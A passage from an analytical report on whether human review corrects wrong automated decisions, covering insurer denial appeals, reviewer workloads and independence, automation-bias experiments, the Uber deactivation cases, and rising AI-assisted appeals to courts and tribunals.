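The value of *s* comes from the sample, in which insurers reversed every wrong denial that someone appealed. If these numbers are roughly right, Shavell was correct that people who lose have useful information, since they or their doctors were about four times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. Yet nearly four out of five wrong denials still stood after three months, almost entirely because nobody had appealed them, so better reviewers would have made little difference.

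The estimate of *f* is the least certain. The audit estimated that 2.8% of all denials were wrong and later reversed by insurers, but the figure could be as high as 5.7% within the margin of error. At 5.7%, nearly all reversals would have been of wrong denials, *f* would be much lower, and the correction rate would be about 43% instead of 21%.

The two sources also count different things. KFF's figures cover every insurer for a full year and include partial denials, while the audit covered one week at insurers with nearly 80% of members and stopped counting reversals after three months. The audit counted a denial as wrong if the request met Medicare's coverage rules, but insurers could add some clinical criteria of their own, and HHS OIG couldn't always tell whether a criterion was allowed. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria more closely, so today's error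 rate may differ.

The same audit examined refusals, made by both staff and software, to pay for care that patients had already received. It found that 18.1% were wrong and that insurers reversed about 35% of those within three months. In one case, an insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer's handling of disputes had not exposed the error. The insurer noticed it only when the inspector general requested the file as part of a random sample, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

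### Software that learns from its reversals

An organisation might use reversals to retrain the software that makes its first decisions. If some groups appeal less than others, the software will learn less about its mistakes in their cases.

Suppose a program wrongly refuses 200 people in each of two groups every year. People in Group A appeal half of these refusals, and people in Group B appeal a tenth. Reviewers reverse every wrong refusal they see. Suppose also each reversal prevents the program from making one similar mistake the following year.

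| | Wrong refusals, Group A | Wrong refusals, Group B | Reversals, Group A | Reversals, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 180 | 50 | 18 |
| Year 3 | 50 | 162 | 25 | 16 |

The program treated the groups equally at first, but by the third year it wrongly refused more than three times as many people in Group B as in Group A. Someone who monitored only the reversals would still think Group A had the bigger problem. They would also see total reversals fall from 120 to 41 and might conclude that errors had fallen by two-thirds, when errors had fallen by less than half.

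The direction of the bias depends on how the developers treat refusals that nobody appealed. In the earlier example of an insurer with richer and poorer customers, reviewers reversed 2.5% of all refusals of poorer customers and 5% of all refusals of richer ones. If the developers label every unchallenged refusal as correct, the program learns that its refusals of poorer customers are more reliable. If they train it only on reviewed cases, where the reversal rates are 50% for poorer customers and 37.5% for richer ones, it learns the opposite. Both conclusions could be wrong.

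Developers could correct for unequal uptake by giving more weight to reversals from people who seldom appeal. In the table above, each reversal would count twice in Group A and ten times in Group B, which gives the true total of 200 wrong refusals for each group in the first year. But to set these weights, developers would have to know how often each group appeals *wrong* refusals. They can't learn that from appeals alone, so they would need to audit a random sample of each group's refusals.

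### Mistakes that nobody has a reason to appeal

People don't ask for a review of a decision that wrongly favours them. Shavell's 2006 article gives the example of Social Security benefits, where only the claimant can appeal. An official who underpays by more than the cost of an appeal risks a reversal, but one who overpays by any amount does not. If managers judge officials by their reversals, an official could avoid them entirely by approving every claim.

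Software that learns from reversals can drift the same way. Suppose a program scores insurance claims for credibility and refuses any that score below 50. Reversals show that many claims scoring between 45 and 50 were genuine, so the insurer lowers the threshold to 45. The insurer now also pays the false claims in that range, and no customer will challenge those payments. Reversals will fall whether the newly paid claims are mostly genuine or mostly false.

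Review can catch some of these mistakes when somebody has a reason to object, such as a person who reported a post that stayed up or a borrower who was given a loan they couldn't afford. But a benefit claimant who knows that their award is too generous has an incentive not to report it.

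## Checking whether the reviewer really reviews

Review corrects a wrong refusal only if the reviewer notices the error, and some reviewers notice far more often than others. In the 2019 audit's sample, Medicare Advantage insurers corrected every wrong denial that reached them on appeal, while British immigration reviewers caught only about two in five wrong refusals in the inspectors' sample. Reversal rates can't explain this gap, but an outsider can check whether the reviewer has authority to change the outcome, access to the facts and reasons, enough time, and independence from the first decision.

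| Test | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A job description that lets staff overrule the software | Records of staff overruling it, and of how managers responded |
| Access | A policy of considering all relevant information | A reviewer's screen that shows the original documents and the person's reply |
| Time | Days until the person gets an answer | Working minutes per case, with upheld refusals counted separately |
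| Independence | A different name on the second letter | Decisions that reviewers reach before they see the first outcome |

A reviewer has to pass all four tests. An employee of the French insurer who has full authority and plenty of time will still uphold the refusal of the householder's claim if the screen doesn't show her invoice.

Reviewers can have authority on paper but not in practice. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives an example in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that it finalised that July. A manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. The regulator also warns that staff may avoid challenging an algorithm if they expect to be punished for their own mistakes. Agreeing with the software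 is safer for reviewers if they have to answer for wrongly overturning a refusal but not for wrongly upholding one.

Performance measures can have the same effect. In 2017 DWP disclosed that one of its measures for reconsideration was that staff should uphold 80% of original decisions. They upheld 87.5% in 2016–17. Staff could still change any decision they thought was wrong, but a team that changed 30% would have failed the measure even if all of those decisions had been wrong. DWP later dropped the measure.

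Independence is harder to judge when software made the first decision. A reviewer who starts from the software's score may never form a separate opinion, even though there is no colleague to offend. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having staff decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with it. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged, so that staff can't assume everyone they review is suspicious.

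British guidance covers reviewers' authority and access to data in more detail than their time or independence. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) expects reviewers to have discretion to alter the decision, suitable training, and all the data the system used. They must also consider any new evidence from the person. The regulator wants organisations to record how each review was done, and regards frequent reversals as a possible sign of faults in the software. Its list for reviewers includes no minimum time and no rule about who they should report to. The planned statutory code will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

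### Two signatures and an interview

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real human involvement in a case about four Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

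The lower court had accepted this account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains that the court found meaningful human intervention because specialised staff investigated each alert and two of them had to agree.

On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that the staff worked remotely from Kraków and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

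Uber said it had held a personal interview with the remaining driver before deactivating the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a person had really been involved in that decision. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it can bring in facts the software lacked. It isn't conclusive, since the interviewer may have already decided, but Uber offered no comparable evidence for the other three drivers.

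A second signature adds protection only if the second employee judges the case independently. Suppose each employee notices 30% of false fraud alerts, and either can stop a deactivation. If they judge independently, 49% of false alerts get through (0.7 × 0.7). If the second copies the first, 70% get through.

The drivers also needed to know what they were accused of doing. The messages to the three successful drivers had not specified the breach, while the fourth driver's message described the behaviour. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on this judgment and two related ones, the court requires companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their approximate weights, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber and its competitor Ola couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited this right to solely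 automated decisions, so a company that proves its staff were meaningfully involved can avoid giving the explanation, even if an algorithm did most of the work. Metikoš would prefer a broader right.

The dispute continued after Uber lost the case. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. The deactivations were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent suspensions for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint.

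The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different failures. The regulator found no human intervention at all, whereas the appeal court considered a procedure that supposedly included two people. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber is appealing the fine. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

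Both cases were about first decisions, but European guidelines set a similar standard for reviews on request. As the ICO quotes them, the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

### Careful reading for the winners

A process can include real human judgment for some people and none for others. The ICO examined employers that use software to score job applicants. Most employers thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were often unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In its case study, a manager trained to review everyone studies the "green" candidates but only glances at the "red" ones before clicking to reject them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

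An average time per case would hide this. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 180 red ones. The average is just over a minute, which seems short but plausible, even though each rejected candidate got only five seconds. For a right to review, the time spent on upheld refusals matters most, because a reviewer who reverses a decision has usually read some of the case.

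### From four hours to under two minutes

Few organisations publish how long reviewers spend on a case, but workloads give a rough idea. The estimates below assume a 7.5-hour working day and 240 working days a year.

Since 2007 the US Social Security Administration has expected each of its disability judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. The judges hold hearings and often have hundreds of pages of medical records to read. The Home Office's 2025 target was 1.8 ordinary reviews a day for applicants already in Britain.

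Content moderators work much faster. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram and that Facebook's moderators examined some 3 million items a day. If they worked five days a week, each handled about 280 items per shift. Most of these were first decisions.

TikTok's first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, in 2023, listed about 6,100 moderators for the EU. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 15.4 million complaints. If it still had that many moderators and they did nothing else, each would have handled about 20 complaints per working day. Moderators also make first decisions, so they must have less time per complaint than this suggests, unless software settles part of each complaint.

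| Reviewer | Cases per person | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office caseworker | 1.8 a day | about 4 hours |
| US disability judge | 500–700 a year | 2.6–3.6 hours |
| TikTok moderator, complaints only | about 20 a day | at most 22 minutes |
| Facebook moderator, 2020 | about 280 a day | under 2 minutes |

The table shows whether a reviewer had time to go through the material. A disability judge could read most of a 600-page file in three hours, but a moderator with under two minutes couldn't watch a ten-minute video to the end. The table doesn't rank the quality of review, because some cases need less time than others. A moderator can recognise a wrongly removed photo in two seconds, but nobody can assess a bad back that quickly.

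Benefit reconsiderations are missing from the table because DWP publishes how long claimants wait but not how many cases each member of staff handles. Waiting time is a poor substitute because it can far exceed the time spent on the review. Home Office applicants waited about a year on average in 2024 for a review that should take a caseworker about four hours.

Too little time can also produce too many reversals, so a high reversal rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is examining cases properly. In fiscal year 2010, David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases, which left about 1.4 hours for each. He awarded benefits in all but four. He later went to prison for taking payments from Eric Conn, a lawyer whose clients' claims he had approved.

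### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

A 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied using a system called PxDx. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, which comes to roughly 100 hours of work. The system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, it sent the claim to a doctor to sign off the denial. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

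Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology for common, relatively cheap procedures, did not use AI, and helped doctors get paid faster. Patients had already received the care, so the company said the process could not deny them treatment. That fairly answers the concern that Cigna was refusing operations in a second, but patients could still be billed. It is also unclear from this response what the doctor's signature added, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

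These were first decisions, not appeals, so the figure can't be used to estimate how carefully Cigna's appeals staff worked. But their work matters more if no doctor opened the file the first time, because the person handling the appeal may be the first to read it. Cigna estimated in one of its own documents that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so possibly nobody read the files of the other 95%.

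### How people respond to bad advice

Even a reviewer with time and authority may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Experimenters usually test for it by giving people recommendations that contain deliberate errors and counting how many of the errors they miss.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published one of the largest such experiments in 2025. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Their own preferences and beliefs about what their employer wanted also affected the outcome.

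Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a similar effect in 2025, when 528 people chose applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased towards one group, they followed it in around 90% of cases.

Training and experience do not fully protect reviewers from wrong AI advice. In another 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice in three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. In a 2023 German study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with answers from a supposed AI system. The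 most experienced were right 82% of the time when the system's answer was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy was 80% when the answer was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

None of this proves that people trust machines more than they trust other people. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. So replacing the software with an official might not make a reviewer more sceptical. Reviewers may defer to any confident answer they see before thinking about the case.

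### Mistaken scores on a child-welfare hotline

People can catch software's mistakes in the right conditions. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where staff decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. A fault made the program calculate some of its inputs wrongly, often by recording information from the county's databases as zero. Nobody noticed the fault for some time, so staff unknowingly took part in something close to an experiment.

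De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the scores staff should have seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction, leaving out those the law required staff to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Staff had evidently found signs of danger that the displayed score missed. The later investigations supported their judgment, because the county opened a case or provided services far more often for these families.

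Staff still had the caller's account and the original database records, so they could see a family's history even when the program had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both conditions important but can't measure their separate effects. They also doubt whether staff hired later would do as well.

The results are less encouraging for people whom software has wrongly marked as a risk. Staff were clearly better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high, and they responded noticeably to overestimates only at the top of the scale. If a placement score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate. Staff still investigated 57% of the reports that reached this level only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all reports at that level. Some of those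 investigations may have been justified, since a corrected score below 18 can still be high. But the study offers only modest evidence that staff are good at spotting exaggerated risk, which is the skill a family reported in error would want in a reviewer.

The results are also about the first human decision, which staff made alongside the program. A review on request comes later, after a refusal, when the person affected has had a chance to find out what the software got wrong.

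### Green's objection, and what a complaint adds

Ben Green draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the wider research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people mostly can't do what oversight rules expect of them, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and to know when to overrule it. He argues that the rules then do harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can justify adopting software it couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the official who signs each decision. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although managers chose the software and the workload.

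Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert are less willing to give up on human intervention, but agree that it can't work alone. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022) treats it less as an individual's right than as part of an organisation's duty to show that it controls its own decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert want organisations to check whether human intervention is meaningful, both before introducing a system and while it is running, using the impact assessments that data protection law already requires.

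Green's first step applies best to routine sign-off. Someone who confirms 200 refusals a day sees the same data as the software and has no particular reason to doubt any of them. A complaint gives the reviewer new information and a reason to doubt the refusal. The householder tells the insurer that the pipe burst on 5 June, not 6 May, and sends the plumber's invoice. The reviewer doesn't need to understand the software to see that it has the wrong date. The ICO's draft also distinguishes human involvement during a decision from human intervention afterwards, and spot checks don't meet the requirement for intervention because the affected person doesn't start them.

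The Allegheny results support this reply, since the staff there also had information that the score left out. But the reply holds only if new information can reach the reviewer. Ordinary British immigration reviews mostly exclude new evidence, and an American credit dispute may reach the lender as a short code without the consumer's letter. In such procedures, a review on request is close to routine sign-off, and Green's objection applies almost in full.

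How much a complaint helps also depends on what the person knows. A customer can correct a date, but a driver accused of "fraudulent activity" can't rebut an allegation nobody has described. A job applicant with a low "adaptability" score has even less to offer, because there may be no fact to correct. An experiment could test how much a complaint helps by giving reviewers the same wrong refusals with and without the person's letter. The experiments described above tested how people respond to advice, but none included an argument from the person affected.

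Even a complete answer to Green's first step would not answer the second. An agency might review every complaint well and use that fact to defend software that wrongly refuses thousands of people who never complain. Lawmakers who accept a system because it offers human review should therefore ask for both the uptake rate and evidence about the reviewers.

### The same case before different reviewers

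If review corrects errors, the outcome should depend mainly on the case, but often it also depends heavily on who reviews it. In a 2017 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) analysed disability hearings from 2007 to 2015. After adjusting for characteristics of the claimant, judge and hearing office, it estimated that the chance of an award in a typical case could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges.

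Immigration courts have shown even larger gaps. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. These were usually the first rulings by a judge, not reviews of an earlier judge's ruling, and the researchers couldn't adjust for every difference between cases. Still, the court assigned cases more or less at random, so differences in the strength of the claims are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

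Variation this large puts a lower limit on mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 similar appeals, and one reverses 20 refusals while the other reverses 80. If 20 of the 100 refusals were wrong, the second reviewer made at least 60 mistakes. If 50 were wrong, each reviewer made at least 30. Whatever the true number, they made at least 60 mistakes between them in 200 decisions, or 30%. By the same reasoning, the GAO's gap of 46 points means that the two judges at its extremes would, on average, decide a typical case wrongly at least 23% of the time.

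Many disability claims may be hard cases with no single right answer, so two judges can disagree without either making a mistake. A reversal may then be only a second opinion, which weakens the claim that review corrects errors. Suppose 100 people have identical borderline claims, and any official would approve 40% of such claims. The first official refuses 60. If all 60 appeal, the next official approves 24, and the agency reports a 40% reversal rate. The 24 people are better off than before, but their claims were no stronger than those of the 36 who were refused twice.

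Borderline cases are common. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that for 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the outcome depended on which examiner first received the claim. A second opinion could still help if the later reviewer is more careful or has better evidence. To check, an agency could mix some approved claims in with the appeals and hide the first outcome from the reviewers. If they reject approved claims as often as refused ones, they are disagreeing with the first officials rather than correcting their mistakes.

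Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove accuracy either. If ten reviewers all follow the same risk score, they will agree perfectly and repeat every fault in it. An organisation can measure reviewers' accuracy by adding files with known answers to their normal work. If the French insurer added 50 wrong refusals to the queue and its staff reversed 30, they would be correcting about 60% of the wrong refusals they review. Another 50 files with correct refusals would show how often staff reverse those. The test works only if staff can't recognise the planted files and the planted mistakes resemble those the software makes.

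## Projecting what happens when decisions and requests multiply

A reviewer who catches most mistakes in a four-hour review will probably miss many of them in four minutes. The time each case gets depends on how much work arrives and how many people are there to do it. Four numbers determine the amount of work:

Hours of review = decisions × adverse share × uptake rate × hours per review

Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, and people appealed 11.5% of them. If each appeal takes half an hour, and a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases after holidays, training and meetings, the insurers would need about 157 reviewers in total (4.1 million × 0.115 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500).

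| | Denials | Uptake rate | Appeals | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 0.47 million | 157 |
| Higher uptake | 4.1 million | 50% | 2.05 million | 680 |
| Ten times the decisions | 41 million | 11.5% | 4.7 million | 1,570 |
| Both | 41 million | 50% | 20.5 million | 6,800 |

If the insurers in the last row kept only their original 157 reviewers, each appeal would get about 41 seconds.

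The half-hour per case is an assumption. At four hours, roughly what the Home Office allows for an immigration review, every staffing figure would be eight times as large. Still, insurers could probably afford even 6,800 reviewers. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $20 a year for each of the 33 million members. Courts and tribunals can't expand as easily, because governments set their budgets and training and appointing judges takes years.

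### More decisions or more requests

The number of decisions grows when software makes each one so cheap that an organisation makes decisions it used to skip, not simply because software replaces officials. A benefits agency that checked each award every three years could have software check it every month, which would give each claimant 36 chances of an adverse decision over three years instead of one.

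Requests can also grow while the number of decisions stays the same, for instance because a chatbot tells people about their rights and writes their request letters. An organisation chooses to make extra decisions, so it can plan for them and spend some of what it saves on reviewers, but it has much less warning of extra requests.

The two kinds of growth also affect errors differently. In the earlier example, the French insurer refused 1,000 claims, about 112 of them wrongly, and corrected 40 of those mistakes after 100 customers asked for review. With ten times as many refusals of the same quality, and ten times as many reviewers, it would correct 400 mistakes and leave 720 uncorrected, so the correction rate would still be 36%.

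Now suppose the insurer still refuses 1,000 claims but 500 customers ask for review. If the 400 extra requests come at random from the 900 previously unchallenged refusals, about 32 of them will concern wrong refusals. The insurer will then correct 72 of its 112 mistakes, so the correction rate rises to 64%, while the reversal rate falls from 40% to about 14%. A manager who saw only the reversal rate might complain of frivolous requests, even though review was correcting many more mistakes. The extra corrections do take more work, because the insurer finds one mistake in every 12.5 of the new reviews, compared with one in every 2.5 before.

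### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

If an office can complete 1,000 reviews a week but receives 1,100 requests, its queue grows by 100 a week. After a year, 5,200 people are waiting, and a new request takes more than five weeks to reach a reviewer. After five years, the wait is half a year. The queue keeps growing unless the office hires more people, works faster or turns requests away, or the wait becomes so long that fewer people ask.

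Waits can lengthen well before requests exceed capacity, because reviewers' spare time on quiet days can't be saved for busy ones. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average length of a review, where *u* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. The model assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others. If reviews average half an hour, the average wait is two working hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, nine and a half hours at 95%, and about 50 hours at 99%.

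A large team that shares one queue can run closer to capacity because random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but it remains vulnerable to surges like the one that hit the Home Office's review unit in 2021. An office that can complete 1,000 reviews a week needs 100 weeks to clear a surge of 5,000 extra requests if it normally receives 950 a week, but only 25 weeks if it normally receives 800.

A review system can fall behind even as it completes more cases. Rozenberg reports in *Tribunals under pressure* that Britain's immigration tribunal completed 39% more cases over a year but received 49% more. Its open caseload rose by 68%, to 152,000.

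The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that keeping queues at their early 2021 level would have required only 13% more capacity in the benefits tribunal over the following four years, and 35% more in the immigration tribunal. Instead, the backlog of appeals against public bodies reached nearly 330,000 in early 2026, above its previous peak in 2013. Immigration appeals took 61 weeks on average, up from 23 at the start of 2013.

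The average case also takes more of a judge's time than it once did. The benefits and immigration tribunals complete about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s, perhaps because simpler cases no longer reach them. But that rate has been fairly flat since 2018–19, so the IFS attributes the recent backlog mainly to a rise in appeals.

### 84 cases of "agentic flooding"

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports the widest search for AI's effect on demand. The paper defines "agentic flooding" as AI agents causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents.

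The researchers used a language model to list 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, from benefits and courts to freedom-of-information requests. Further automated searches gathered evidence, and a person checked the results. A service entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, evidence beyond raw volume figures showed that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

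The search found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The 84 cases are less than 4% of the services screened, but that isn't an estimate of how common flooding is. The model was used to look for likely examples, which raises the share, but cases counted only if someone had publicly blamed AI, which lowers it.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method also can't establish that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 cases came with figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials in different countries would have to have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere have read the same news about AI and may give the same explanation as a result.

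Of the 84 cases, 76 involved longer or more complex requests, 50 involved more requests, and 42 involved both. If this pattern is typical, AI may increase the hours per review more often than it increases the uptake rate. But officials can spot AI more easily in a rambling letter than in a short online form, so the dataset probably overstates the difference.

The German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are the closest parallel to a right of review. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants were challenging denials with money at stake more often, but there is no evidence that they were more likely to win.

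### What the surging institutions report

| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the European Ombudsman | 2,264 (2024) | 3,490 (2025) | +54% |
| Complaints to the European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 (2024) | 2,725 (2025) | nearly five times as many |
| Cases at Australia's Fair Work Commission | about 44,000 (2024–25) | 50,000–55,000 (2025–26, forecast) | +14% to +25% |
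| Judicial review applications in England and Wales | 2,953 (2024) | 3,647 (2025) | +24% |

The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, believes the rise in complaints is partly due to AI tools suggesting the office to people who need help with the EU administration. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how those institutions use personal data, also linked the surge to AI. Most complaints to the supervisor were inadmissible and concerned companies, national authorities and international organisations, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Some of the people who sent them may have had a good case but followed a chatbot's advice to take it to the wrong office.

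The Fair Work Commission, Australia's tribunal for workplace disputes, handled a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023. Cases then rose by nearly a third in 2023–24 and by a tenth the year after. The commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said in a speech that "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause. Tomlinson and Meers quote the speech in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* but consider it unclear where, or how far, AI is responsible for rising caseloads. The timing also gives reason for doubt, because the larger increase came in the earlier year, when far fewer people used chatbots.

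A surge in claims can easily look bigger than it is, as British employment tribunals show. Claims brought by one person rose by 50% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But claims in which several people sue the same employer fell by 73%, and the number of new cases across all tribunals was stable, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026*. In the next quarter, single claims were up by 28%, but the tribunals also completed 6% fewer of them, reports Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*. The record backlog therefore comes from both more claims and fewer completions, and AI-written claims can explain only part of it. Judges called the evidence that AI makes claims more complex anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings*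 (2026).

Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court that hears judicial review cases, suspects that people without lawyers are now using AI to file claims. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. If the second half is similar, the year's total will be 44% higher than in 2025. But they note that the increase looks less remarkable when compared with the mid-2010s, and that many things affect the caseload. They also expect AI to have more effect on complaints systems that cost little or nothing to use.

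A large increase in weak AI-written claims should raise the share that judges refuse at the permission stage, where they screen out unarguable cases. It is too early to test this on the latest surge. Only 170 of the applications made in the last three months of 2025 had reached that stage when the first figures came out, and judges found 21 of them totally without merit, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Number of judicial review applications at "highest" since 2017, Government data shows*.

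### Where the appeals came from

The workload formula can help test claims about AI because each cause of growth affects a different term. If chatbots make appeals easier, the uptake rate should rise, whereas more asylum applications should raise the number of decisions.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies broke down the net increase in asylum appeals between 2016 and 2025 by cause. More asylum claims accounted for 69% of the increase and faster Home Office decisions for 35%, while a lower refusal rate offset 11%. Refused applicants also became more likely to appeal, but this accounted for only 6%, so AI can explain little of the increase by making people more likely to appeal.

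AI could explain more of the growth in appeals over support for children with special educational needs. Parents and young people brought 18 appeals for every 100 requests for an assessment in 2025–26, up from about eight in 2016–17, and this rise in the rate accounts for 44% of the growth. But the comparison starts six years before ChatGPT, and families who appeal nearly always win, so they have good reason to appeal even without AI.

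Personal Independence Payment (PIP) provides the strongest evidence against a general surge in challenges. Challenging a refusal is free and depends heavily on written explanation, so AI should make it easier. Yet between 2019–20 and 2025–26, appeals fell by 8% while applications rose by 9%. The share of refused applicants who asked for reconsideration fell from just over 40% to just over 30%, and fewer of those who lost at that stage went on to appeal. AI could have prevented a steeper fall, but it didn't produce a surge in appeals in those years.

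That may be changing, given the 55% rise in appeals to the benefits tribunal in April to June 2026. To find out whether AI contributed, someone would need to compare those appeals with the number of refusals that led to them.

### American lawsuits without lawyers

The most detailed research on AI and filing concerns US federal civil courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. An AI detector flagged 18% of sampled complaints from early 2026, but only one of 800 written before capable chatbots existed.

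Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy accept this. It points to other possible causes, including rising household debt and federal agencies that stopped suing on people's behalf in 2025. It also criticises AI detectors, which can miss edited text and wrongly flag people writing in a second language. The detector wrongly flagged one of 800 older complaints, which answers part of that criticism because those complaints were real court documents. Debt and politics are harder to rule out, though an explanation based on them would have to account for why the share barely moved until fiscal year 2023 and then jumped.

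These cases are mostly new lawsuits rather than challenges to an official decision. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that self-representation rose most in civil rights cases and a broad group of claims under other federal laws. In Social Security and immigration cases, where people are usually challenging a government agency, the self-represented share fell by 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. A good lawyer may matter more in those cases, or lawyers may be easier to get, since many take disability cases without charging in advance. Whatever the reason, the overall rise is a poor basis for predicting a surge in benefit appeals, because it came from other kinds of cases.

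### Who gets help from AI

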